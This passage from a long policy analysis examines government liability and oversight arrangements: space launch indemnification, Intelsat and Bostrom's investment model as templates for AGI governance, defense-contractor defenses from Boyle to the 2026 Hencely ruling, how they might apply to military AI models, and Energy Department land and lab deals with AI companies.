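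The company also has to show that it can pay. For each license, the FAA estimates the largest loss to outsiders that it considers reasonably likely, ignoring losses with a probability below one in ten million. The company must have insurance or assets to cover that amount, up to $500 million. Since 1988 the government has promised to cover the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, which is now roughly $4 billion. The company is liable for everything above that. If the FAA had required the full $500 million of insurance, the losses from a $10 billion accident inside the United States would be divided as follows.

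| Who pays | Limit | Share of a $10 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The company's insurer | $500 million | $500 million |
| The federal government | About $4 billion, if Congress votes the money | $4 billion |
| The company | None | $5.5 billion |

Unlike a nuclear operator, a launch company is liable for damages above the government's $4 billion layer, and it would also owe that $4 billion if Congress refused to appropriate it. The government does not cover a launch licensee's willful misconduct, though it does cover that of a contractor running a nuclear weapons plant. But it charges the launch company nothing for this coverage, whereas reactor owners used to pay a token fee.

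The main argument for the arrangement in 1988 was foreign competition. France covered claims against Arianespace, the European launch company, above a much lower threshold, and American firms said they would lose customers to it. The federal government has not had to pay a claim so far. That could mean the promise costs very little, or that nothing has yet gone badly wrong over a city. The case for free cover is weaker now that SpaceX, an American company, dominates the world market and could probably pay a $4 billion claim itself. Congress has always given the promise an end date, and the 2015 extension covered applications received by September 30, 2025. Protection for later applications depends on further votes.

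Congress told the FAA to promote the industry it licenses, which weakens its supervision as it did the Atomic Energy Commission's. On January 16, 2025, a SpaceX Starship broke up in flight and scattered debris over the Turks and Caicos Islands, where it damaged a car. The islands are a British territory, so the United States would have been liable to Britain for any injuries. The FAA ordered an investigation but allowed the next flight before the investigation had closed, and that Starship also broke up, on March 6. The decision may have been reasonable, since the agency had done a safety review in between, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would probably not let a reactor restart while an accident investigation was still open.

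Supervision also weakens after launch. The FAA licenses launches and re-entries, the FCC licenses radio frequencies, and the Commerce Department licenses satellites that photograph the Earth. No agency has clear authority over a private space station or a craft that repairs other satellites, although Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "continuing" supervision of both.

People on board get the least protection. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA from regulating the design or operation of spacecraft for the safety of their occupants, and it has extended the ban several times, most recently to January 1, 2028. The FAA can act only after a death, a serious injury or a dangerous close call. Operators must tell passengers in writing what the risks are and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

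Supporters of the pause argue that early rules would lock in designs before anyone knew which were safest, and that adventurous passengers can choose their own risks. That argument was good in 2004, when private companies had barely begun to fly people, but it is less convincing now that they have flown more than a hundred. Passengers also cannot consent to risks that nobody has looked for. In October 2014 Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo broke apart over California after its co-pilot unlocked the movable tail too early, and he was killed. Federal investigators found that the builder had not considered that a pilot might make this mistake. The FAA had noticed that the builder's hazard analysis did not properly cover human error, but had waived the requirement.

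### Intelsat as a model for AI

Some writers now want to use this history to design institutions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. Forethought recommends Intelsat as a model for a joint AGI project between the United States and its allies. It considers the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and CERN, the European physics laboratory, less suitable models because AGI will mostly serve commercial purposes.

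Its case rests largely on Intelsat's voting rules. Each country's votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States started with 60.1 percent and was guaranteed at least 50.5 percent. Important decisions needed another 12.5 percent from other members, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. For budgets, contracts and launches, this fell to 8.5 percent if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

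The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. Permanent agreements replaced them in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and took management of the system away from Comsat. Intelsat had covered every inhabited continent before then, within eight years of Kennedy announcing the plan. Forethought concludes that a powerful country can share control without losing it, and that a small group of allies can set up a body like Intelsat quickly by leaving the hard questions for later.

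The record supports that for satellites. But Washington had more leverage over AT&T and Europe than it has over AI companies today, because nobody in the West could reach orbit without an American government rocket. AI companies own their models and most of their computing power. Forethought acknowledges that this makes its plan harder to carry out, though it expects governments to become more involved. It does not claim that an international AGI project would be a good idea.

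A second objection is that Forethought measures Intelsat's success by coverage, speed and American influence, while an AGI project would also have to avoid catastrophic accidents. Intelsat offers few lessons about that because its satellites posed hardly any danger to outsiders. The harm it could do was to competitors, and the members' immunity left one of them, PanAmSat, without a remedy. Forethought lists membership, voting, benefit-sharing, enforcement and the spread of dangerous technology as questions for later work, but not liability. A rule from space law would fit here. If an international organization has accepted the Liability Convention and fails to pay for damage, the claimant can collect from its member states.

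*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that companies develop AGI and open their shares to investors everywhere, including foreign governments. In the version with a single leading company, the host government could give it subsidies, tax breaks and regulatory waivers, make it harder for rivals to get advanced chips, and agree not to enforce antitrust law against it. No one country could own more than, say, 20 percent. The government would keep the power to set safety standards and halt development, but would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it.

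The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. An American project scores 0.96 even if every American shares in it equally, while global stock ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92. The gap is small, but it favors his plan on profits. The comparison is less informative about control because, as Bostrom acknowledges, fund managers cast many small investors' votes for them.

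Bostrom wants politicians and wealthy people in many countries to own shares so that they will resist any attempt to seize the company. This is the plan's central advantage but also its main danger, because shareholders who oppose confiscation will often oppose an expensive safety rule as well. In 1773 many members of Parliament held East India Company stock when they voted on its rescue, and their stake did not make them stricter with the Company. Shareholders also risk only what they invested, so spreading the shares around the world would not spread the losses from an accident.

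Bostrom would presumably reply that governments can still regulate, and that any realistic alternative has similar problems. Both points are fair. He acknowledges that ordinary rulemaking would be too slow for fast-moving AI, and suggests regular meetings with a government task force or placing officials inside the company. But he treats the content of safety rules as outside the paper's scope, even though the government writing them would have a large stake in the company's success.

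One of his proposals could be useful for safety. He suggests deterring the host government from seizing the company by giving several countries cryptographic keys to its data centers. The data centers would shut down if, for example, two-thirds of those countries withheld their approval. In the paper, the countries use this power to protect their investment, but the keys would also let them stop the company after a serious accident, if the agreement allowed that.

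## Defense contractors and the defense of following government orders

Since 2000, Comsat has been liable for its conduct at Intelsat unless it was carrying out a written instruction from the US government. Defense contractors claim a similar protection, but for most of them no statute defines it. Judges have had to work out how much of a decision the government must make itself before the company that carried it out is no longer liable for the harm.

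### Agent Orange

During the Vietnam War the US military sprayed more than 11 million gallons of Agent Orange, a mixture of two weedkillers, to strip the forests that hid enemy troops. The mixture contained traces of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product of manufacturing. The Defense Department ordered Agent Orange from chemical companies under the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president make firms fill military orders ahead of their other business. Officials specified the formula and told the companies to identify the contents of each drum only with an orange band.

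Veterans who later developed cancer, or whose children had birth defects, blamed the dioxin. They could not sue the government because of a 1950 Supreme Court case, *Feres v. United States*. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes injuries from wartime combat, but the Court also barred service members from using it for any injury "incident to service". One of the men who lost that case had sued because an Army surgeon left a towel in his abdomen. The main justification for the Feres rule is that injured troops already get medical care and disability pay without having to prove fault. Those payments cost the careless unit nothing, so they do little to make it more careful. In 2019 Congress allowed claims for malpractice in military hospitals, but the Defense Department, not a court, decides them.

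The veterans sued the manufacturers instead. Seven companies settled for $180 million in May 1984, hours before the trial was to begin. With interest, the settlement fund paid about 52,000 veterans or their survivors an average of $3,800 and gave $74 million to groups that helped veterans' families.

Two of the companies then asked the government to reimburse their contributions to the settlement, which were $18.8 million from Hercules and $3.1 million from a smaller firm, Wm. T. Thompson. They argued that the government implicitly guarantees a formula when it dictates one, and implicitly promises to cover the consequences when it compels production. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected both arguments by 6 to 2. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the guarantee protects a contractor who cannot do the job because the specifications are bad, but does not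 cover claims that outsiders bring years later. Federal officials also generally cannot make open-ended promises to pay money that Congress has not provided. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, arguing that the companies had had little choice about producing the herbicide and should be allowed to try to prove that officials had made such a promise.

The manufacturers probably did not have to pay. Veterans who stayed out of the settlement lost their cases. In 2008 a federal appeals court in New York held that the companies were protected because officials had approved the formula and the companies had not concealed dangers unknown to the government. The same court rejected a suit by Vietnamese people who said the spraying had made them ill.

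Taxpayers have paid far more than the manufacturers for illnesses linked to Agent Orange. Since 1991 the Department of Veterans Affairs has presumed that the herbicide caused certain diseases in Vietnam veterans, and it now spends billions of dollars a year on these cases. Many veterans had already been sick for a decade or more by 1991. Vietnamese claimants got nothing from American courts. No court decided whether the officials who chose the formula had been careless.

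### *Yearsley* and *Boyle*

The contractor defense dates from a 1940 case about the Missouri River. The W. A. Ross Construction Company had built dikes for the government to improve navigation, and the river washed away nearly 100 acres of the Yearsley family's farm, as the engineers had expected. The Supreme Court held that the company owed nothing because the government had validly authorized the work and the company had followed its instructions. The Yearsleys could still seek compensation from the government, since the Constitution requires it to pay for property it takes. An injured soldier who loses to a contractor usually can't recover from the government instead, because of the Feres rule.

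In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward because water pressure holds an outward-opening hatch shut. The military contract required the hatch to open outward. A jury awarded $725,000.

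In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by 5 to 4 that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

- Government officials approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

Justice Scalia reasoned that the government is immune when its officials choose a design, and that if contractors were liable for those choices, they would raise their prices and taxpayers would pay anyway. He added the duty to warn because contractors would otherwise have a reason to hide dangers, since disclosing them might lose them the contract.

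Justice William Brennan, writing for three of the four dissenters, replied that a company that had sold "such a death trap" to a commercial customer would have had to pay Boyle's family. Like liability, state taxes and safety rules raise contractors' prices, and nobody thinks contractors should escape those. He also noted that contractors had lobbied Congress for years for such a defense without getting one. Brennan was right that the Court was making a rule Congress had declined to make. Scalia's strongest reply is that a jury deciding which way a military hatch should open is reviewing a choice that the Federal Tort Claims Act was meant to keep from juries.

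Another weakness of the legal test is that it requires a supplier to disclose only the dangers it actually knows about. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a product has a flaw that would do $100 million of harm, and $5 million of product testing would find it. An ordinary seller faces $10 million of expected liability, so it pays for the testing. A contractor whose specifications the government has approved owes nothing for the harm if it doesn't look. Liability law therefore gives it no reason to test, though it may still do so to protect its reputation or because the government insists.

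### Two rulings in 2026

In 2014 GEO Group, a private prison company, was holding Alejandro Menocal at an immigration detention center it ran for the federal government in Colorado. GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay and could put those who refused in solitary confinement for up to 72 hours. It paid them a dollar a day for other work, such as cooking and laundry. Menocal sued on behalf of the detainees, claiming that the cleaning was forced labor and that GEO had unjustly profited from the dollar-a-day work. GEO replied that the government had authorized both policies. In 2022 the trial judge found that nothing in the contract required GEO to adopt them, so the case would have to go to trial.

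GEO appealed immediately. Defendants usually cannot appeal until their case ends, but those with immunity from suit often can, because immunity is a right not to face trial. In February 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against GEO. Justice Elena Kagan explained that immunity protects people even if they broke the law, whereas the *Yearsley* defense protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully and within its instructions. The government's immunity does not pass to the companies it hires. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought this test was too simple, because police officers and other officials can have immunity that depends partly on whether they broke the law.

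The ruling prevents other contractors from delaying a trial with the same kind of appeal. GEO's appeal began when the case was eight years old and held up the trial for more than three years. The ruling did not decide whether GEO's policies were legal.

The more important decision came two months later, in a case over a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. On Veterans Day that year, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked at the base, walked toward a crowd gathering there for a race. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off a suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who is permanently disabled.

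Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided services at the base. The Army required its contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had cleared Nayeb despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But Fluor was supposed to keep him in constant view whenever he left his work site. According to the Army's investigation, Fluor let him check out tools he did not need for his job, and he used them to build the bomb on the base. On the day of the attack, nobody noticed he was missing for nearly an hour. The Army named Fluor's "complacency and its lack of reasonable supervision" as the main cause of the attack.

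Hencely could not sue the Army, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The federal appeals court for that region rejected the case, ruling that federal law preempted, or displaced, his claims. It held that in wartime nobody could bring state-law claims over combat activities against a contractor under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by 6 to 3 in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no law passed by Congress blocked the suit, and that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government told it to do what the victim is suing over. Here the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" Fluor's conduct. He relied on an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. The manufacturer can meet that specification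 with a safe machine, so it has no defense if it builds an unsafe one. Thomas also noted that the Defense Department had told contractors in 2008, years before the bombing, not to expect the government's immunity to cover their own negligence.

Alito's dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined, makes a serious argument that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to make war. Fluor has said it will blame the Army, so a jury may have to judge whether officers should have let a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers may question commanders and ask for secret documents, and the judge may have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016. Contractors might start weighing a commander's instructions against what a jury could decide years later. If both Fluor and the Army were at fault, Fluor might have to pay all the compensation because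 the Army is immune.

Thomas answered that the lower court had itself concluded that it could decide the claims without judging any military decision. This is convincing for the failure to escort Nayeb, since the Army wrote the escort rule and found that Fluor had broken it, but less so for the rest of the trial, because Fluor can hardly defend itself without bringing up the Army's decision to clear Nayeb. Alito left open whether Hencely could have sued under federal law, which nobody had asked the Court to decide.

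The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, so Hencely still has to prove his claim. Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that defense contractors were expected to rethink their contract prices. Higher prices would cost taxpayers money, as Scalia predicted in *Boyle*, but they would also make the government pay something for using careless contractors.

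### Indemnity and priority orders

A contractor that does not want to rely on the courts can ask the government for an indemnity. A 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, lets the president relax contracting rules to aid national defense. Under it, the heads of the military departments can promise to cover claims that exceed the contractor's insurance and arise from risks the contract defines as "unusually hazardous", such as those of rocket fuel or explosives. Hercules had no such promise in its contracts, which is one reason it lost in 1996.

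An indemnity is much better for victims than the contractor defense, because they can still sue and there is money to pay them. It is worse for taxpayers, and it weakens the contractor's incentive to be careful. The standard clause covers outsiders' claims even if the contractor's top managers caused the harm deliberately, as does the government's promise to companies that run nuclear weapons plants. In 2003 the Army gave the contractor KBR an indemnity for repairing Iraqi oil facilities. Soldiers from the Oregon National Guard later sued KBR over a carcinogenic chemical at a water plant it was restoring, and in 2012 a jury awarded twelve of them about $85 million. An appeals court threw out the verdict, ruling that Oregon was the wrong place to sue. Otherwise KBR would have asked the Army to pay.

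Section 707 of the Defense Production Act provides a different protection. Nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Companies have mostly used it against customers whose deliveries were late because of government orders. In 1976 a federal appeals court relied partly on section 707 when it overturned a $24.5 million award to Eastern Air Lines, whose jets McDonnell Douglas had delivered late while it was filling Vietnam War orders. It is much less clear whether section 707 protects a company whose badly designed product injures someone. In *Hercules*, the Supreme Court held only that section 707 is a defense against liability and does not oblige the government to repay a company that settles.

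Most of the president's powers under the Act expire unless Congress renews them, and they lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. They were next due to expire on September 30, 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, extended them to December 11. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the president signed the bill in early September. In October the administration announced $42 million under the Act for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The powers were still in force in early December 2026.

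Section 707 is one of four sections of the Defense Production Act that stay in force even if the rest lapses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). If the president's powers under the act lapse, a company is still protected for orders it has already obeyed, but agencies cannot place new priority contracts. During the 2025 lapse, the law firm Haynes Boone concluded that agencies could arguably still place priority orders under existing priority contracts.

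A House bill would renew the Act until 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would also limit priority orders to times of declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. At present the president only has to find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the military cannot get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

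### Selling an AI model to the military

No court has applied these rules to an AI model. The likely result depends on whether the harm came from the company's general product, from something officials asked for, or from the removal of a safeguard on their orders.

| Source of the harm | Closest precedent | Contractor defense | Whom an injured soldier could sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault in the model sold to everyone | A stock helicopter that the military orders by model number | Probably unavailable | The company |
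| A feature the government specified | Boyle's escape hatch | Available if officials approved that feature in detail and the company disclosed the dangers it knew of | Often nobody |
| A safeguard the government ordered the company to remove | The Missouri River dikes | Strong if the order was lawful | Probably nobody |

Suppose a maintenance unit uses a commercial AI model to summarize inspection records. The summary includes an inspection that never happened, and an aircraft crashes. If the version sold to businesses makes the same mistake, no official chose that flaw. In *Boyle*, the Supreme Court used the example of stock helicopters to show that buying a standard product does not make its design the government's choice.

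The largest case of this kind involved earplugs that 3M sold to the military, which service members said were too short to seal the ear properly. In 2020 a federal judge refused to let 3M use the contractor defense, because the military had not given the company a design to follow. Three years later 3M agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the claims. Someone suing an AI company would have a harder time, because courts disagree about whether software is a "product" under state liability law, and the company would argue that the unit should have checked the summary.

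Suppose an Army contract requires a version of the model that ranks possible targets within ten seconds and never asks the operator for confirmation. An operator in a hurry accepts a wrong answer and kills American soldiers. If the lawsuit is over the missing confirmation step, the company has a good defense, provided it warned the Army of the dangers it knew about. But if the contract had specified only speed and accuracy, it would look more like the order for the air conditioner, and the company could have added the step itself.

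*Boyle* is harder to apply to mistakes that come from training. An engineer can draw a hatch for an officer to approve, but nobody writes a specification for each thing a neural network will do. The company could argue that officials who saw a 4 percent error rate in test results and bought the model anyway had approved that rate. Courts have accepted similar arguments about complex weapons when officials reviewed the design in detail over several years. The argument is reasonable for errors like those in the tests but weak for a kind of failure that nobody had tested for. The duty to warn also protects people less here than it did with helicopters, because companies have to disclose only what they know, and AI companies often don't know why their models fail.

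The company's position is strongest if it normally sells a model that refuses to select targets and officials order a version that doesn't refuse. Any harm the refusal would have prevented then results from the government's decision. The defense still requires a lawful order. In *Hencely*, Thomas cited an 1804 case about a Navy captain named Little, who seized a Danish ship on orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed. The Court made Little pay the owner.

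Section 707 of the Defense Production Act protects a company that follows an order under the Act, even if the order turns out to be invalid. A company worried about the legality of what officials want would therefore be safer with such an order than with an ordinary contract term. The Pentagon reportedly threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic during their 2026 dispute over limits on military use. If it had, the company might have lost control over its safeguards but gained protection from lawsuits.

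A contract that allows the military to use a model for all lawful purposes permits those uses without requiring the company to remove any particular safeguard. In *Hencely*, the justices let a suit go ahead because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the contractor's conduct, so they did not have to decide what happens when officials allow something without requiring it.

The military's decisions may also protect the company when the victims are foreign civilians. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Families sued the companies that had built Aegis, the ship's computerized combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that Congress had meant to keep the military's combat activities out of court, whether the defendant was the government or a supplier. After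 *Hencely*, a supplier probably could not rely on the harm having happened in combat. It would have to show that the families were really challenging the captain's decision to fire, which would be easier if the system had worked properly than if it had misidentified the plane. In 1996, after Iran had taken the US government to the International Court of Justice, the government agreed to pay the families $61.8 million.

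*Boyle* was about equipment, but a model that runs on the company's servers and changes every few weeks is more like a service. Some lower courts have extended the defense to services, though in *Hencely* the Court said that *Boyle* does not squarely cover them. If officials approved the March version of a model and the May version caused the damage, the company would also have trouble showing that the delivered model matched the approved one. Courts also disagree about whether the defense covers products made for civilian agencies. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia has applied it to an ambulance, while the one in San Francisco limits it to military equipment.

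### Who watches defense contractors

Because victims often cannot sue, supervision by the government as customer matters more than it would in an ordinary industry. A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign for the government, can refuse deliveries that do not meet the contract, withhold payment, or cancel the contract even if the company has done nothing wrong. The Defense Contract Management Agency inspects factories and deliveries, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency checks whether companies have charged for costs they did not incur. Most of this work is meant to make sure the government gets what it paid for at a fair price. An inspector would have passed Sikorsky's outward-opening hatch because the contract specified it.

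The Pentagon also has an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that tests whether weapons work and are safe for the troops who use them. Its reports go to Congress, which makes it harder for a program manager to hide bad results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff from 94 people to 46.

Commercial products get even less scrutiny. Federal purchasing rules require agencies to rely on a seller's own quality checks, unless inspection before delivery is customary in that market. This makes sense for office chairs, since millions of other buyers would report defects, but less sense for an AI model that the military uses in ways other customers don't. Some of the Pentagon's deals with AI companies, including the $200 million agreement it signed with OpenAI in June 2025, are also "other transaction" agreements, which avoid most of the standard purchasing rules.

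Whistleblowers can expose fraud that inspectors miss. Under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 after suppliers cheated the Union Army, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Anyone who knows about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. In fiscal year 2024, the government recovered more than $2.9 billion under the Act, most of it from health care companies.

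The defect in 3M's military earplugs first came to light when a rival manufacturer sued under the False Claims Act, alleging that 3M had known about it and had not told the military. In 2018 3M paid the government $9.1 million, of which the rival received about $1.9 million. None of this went to people who had lost their hearing, but the case alerted them to the problem, and they recovered hundreds of times as much in their own lawsuits.

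A false claims suit requires a broken promise that mattered to the government's decision to pay. A supplier that falsely certifies it has run a safety test can owe a great deal of money, but skipping a test the contract never mentions is not a false claim, however dangerous the product turns out to be.

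## Federal land, laboratories and finance for AI companies since 2025

Most AI ventures that the US government has helped since 2025 are its tenants rather than its suppliers. The Department of Energy wants companies to build data centers on its land. In its *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), for two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the department describes the deal as "a real estate transaction" to which federal purchasing rules do not apply. A contracting officer therefore has no product to reject. The False Claims Act also applies to less of the deal, because the company mostly pays the government.

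### Energy Department sites

In April 2025 the Department of Energy named 16 of its sites as well suited to data centers. It later chose four of them, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026): Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Enriching uranium takes a lot of electricity, so the old enrichment plants already have the high-capacity power lines that data center developers elsewhere can wait years for.

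| Support | Scale | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10-gigawatt data center | Groundbreaking in March 2026, leases unfinished in late August |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 gigawatts, more than $100 billion of private money | Partnership signed in July 2026, lease unfinished in late August |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 gigawatt | Lease under negotiation since July 2026 |
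| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 245 acres | Department turned down all proposals for now |
| Idaho National Laboratory | Not settled | Department sought proposals in September 2025, outcome unclear |
| Interior Department land | Not settled | Officials were listing possible sites in September 2026 |
| Genesis Mission | Data, computers and staff of 17 national laboratories | Executive order and first company agreements in late 2025 |
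| Loan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island | $1 billion | Signed in November 2025 |
| Loan guarantee for AI data centers | None | OpenAI's finance chief floated it and withdrew it in November 2025 |

None of these campuses is finished. The largest is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant that was not among the four chosen sites. *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes the department's deal with AEP Ohio, a utility, and SB Energy, which belongs to the Japanese investment company SoftBank. SB Energy plans 10 gigawatts of new generation, including 9.2 from natural gas. Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a US-Japan trade agreement, according to w.media's *U.S. DoE and DoC partner with SoftBank and AEP* (2026).

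Two cabinet secretaries broke ground at Portsmouth on March 20, 2026. Five months later, the Department of Energy was still working on its leases there and at Paducah, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*. A landlord that holds a groundbreaking before settling the lease loses some bargaining power, because its officials would be embarrassed to walk away.

At Paducah, another closed enrichment plant, the investment firm Brookfield will develop and run the data center, and NextEra Energy will build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage. The department's announcement, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026), gives 2031 as the completion date, but *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) gives 2032. Kentucky's utility regulator still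 has to approve the power agreement, so it could hold up the project even though the land is federal.

Savannah River is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 the NNSA chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease there for a 1-gigawatt data center. Natural gas would power it at first and nuclear reactors later.

The department received proposals for Oak Ridge by its December 2025 deadline and then turned them down. A spokesman told Pounds that the department was concentrating on Portsmouth and Paducah and had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge. The two surrounding counties have adopted two-year bans on data centers, but the bans do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge. The department did not give local opposition as a reason for turning down the proposals.

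Local governments cannot apply their zoning rules to the federal tract beside the national laboratory at Oak Ridge, though the department promised to coordinate with them. A news report excerpted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026) describes overcoming local opposition as one of the administration's aims. Local opponents have stopped or delayed dozens of projects on private land, so protection from zoning may be worth more to a developer than cheap rent.

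### Public land and faster permits

President Trump's executive order of July 23, 2025, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, told agencies to find federal land for data centers and speed up environmental reviews. It covers projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. It also tells agencies to presume that federal funding does not trigger a federal environmental review if it covers less than half of a project's cost.

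Environmental reviews at the Energy Department's sites could move quickly too. Bidders at Oak Ridge can draft the assessment of their own project. The department must still make the final decision and cannot let construction begin until the review is complete.

The Interior Department followed in September 2026, when its leaders gave state directors of the Bureau of Land Management, which manages 245 million acres, three days to list land suitable for data centers. *The AI Boom Comes for America's Public Lands* (2026), from the newsletter Our Public Lands & Waters, argues that nobody can judge in three days whether a site has enough water or can support new power plants. It also says the bureau has lost nearly half its staff during Trump's second term. The newsletter campaigns against the policy, but its objection to the deadline is reasonable. Listing a site doesn't commit anyone to developing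 it, though, so how the depleted offices handle the applications that follow will matter more.

### The national laboratories

In November 2025 Trump signed another executive order, launching the Genesis Mission. The Energy Department is to combine the data, supercomputers and scientists of its 17 national laboratories into one AI platform for research. In December the department named 24 organizations that were working with it or wanted to, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The announcement did not include the terms of their agreements.

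The laboratories also host companies' machines. In October 2025 the Department of Energy and the chipmaker AMD announced a partnership worth about $1 billion to build two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department provides the site, the companies provide equipment and much of the money, and both sides use the computing power.

Critics disagree about who gains from such arrangements. Zhang (2025), in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, argues that Washington controlled the patents and the agenda when it built the atomic bomb, but is now an ordinary customer for technology it does not own. Zhang counts six places where the order makes its plans "subject to available appropriations", a fair point because a president cannot appropriate money. But Zhang also describes the government as having become "a mere tenant", which doesn't fit the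 land deals, where the government is the landlord and could set the terms.

The order requires cybersecurity standards for outside partners and clear policies on who owns inventions, but it does not settle who would pay if a model built with laboratory data caused harm. If the laboratory's operator were at fault, victims would have some chance of payment. Under a standard clause in their contracts, the companies and universities that run the laboratories are reimbursed by the government for outsiders' claims that insurance doesn't cover, if Congress has provided the money and their managers did not act in bad faith. An AI company that merely uses the laboratory's data would have this protection only if its agreement included it.

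### The loan guarantee that OpenAI floated

Sarah Friar of OpenAI raised the idea of a federal guarantee at a Wall Street Journal conference on November 5, 2025. She said this "backstop" would make borrowing cheaper and let the company borrow more against the same equity. A guarantee that cut the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points would save $2 billion a year.

Friar withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers. He added that it had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories, which he considered a different matter. OpenAI had by then committed to spend about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

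Trump's July 2025 order told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for large data center projects and listed loan guarantees as one possible form. The Energy Department also lends for the power supply, and its loan office can finance up to 80 percent of an eligible energy project's cost for up to 30 years. In November 2025 it lent $1 billion to Constellation, a power company, to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy for 20 years. Taxpayers bear the risk that Constellation will default, and Microsoft gets the power without borrowing.

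The loan office generally cannot guarantee a loan to a project that will also benefit from other federal help, though a project on federal land can still qualify if it pays the full market rent in cash. This rule protects the Treasury from paying twice, but it doesn't require anyone to set money aside for accidents.

Sacks's refusal of a bailout also doesn't bind a later administration, which might still rescue a large data center owner.

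### Terms of the leases

The signed or draft leases for Portsmouth, Paducah and Savannah River do not appear to be public. The Oak Ridge solicitation is the best available guide to what the department asks of its tenants, although it never led to a lease.

- Insurance: tenants must carry it throughout the lease, but the appendix that should list the requirements consists of one line, "Provided at time of selection."
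- Indemnity: bidders "agree to indemnify and hold harmless the United States" against claims related to the solicitation.
- Termination: the department can end the lease "under certain conditions to be defined in the Lease Agreement".
- Security: each bidder must submit a plan covering cyber, physical and supply chain risks. If the department later finds a serious risk that the tenant cannot reduce, it "may" end the lease.
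- Safety: tenants may not do anything on the land that "adversely affects the adequate protection of the health and safety" of workers, the community or the government.
- Cleanup: tenants must restore the land to its original condition and post a bond to pay for it.

The copy of the solicitation that the news site FedScoop posted has a title page for a draft lease but no lease behind it.

This indemnity requires the company to cover the government, whereas the government indemnifies nuclear weapons contractors. That is better for taxpayers but does nothing for anyone else, because the company has to reimburse the government only if the government has to pay.

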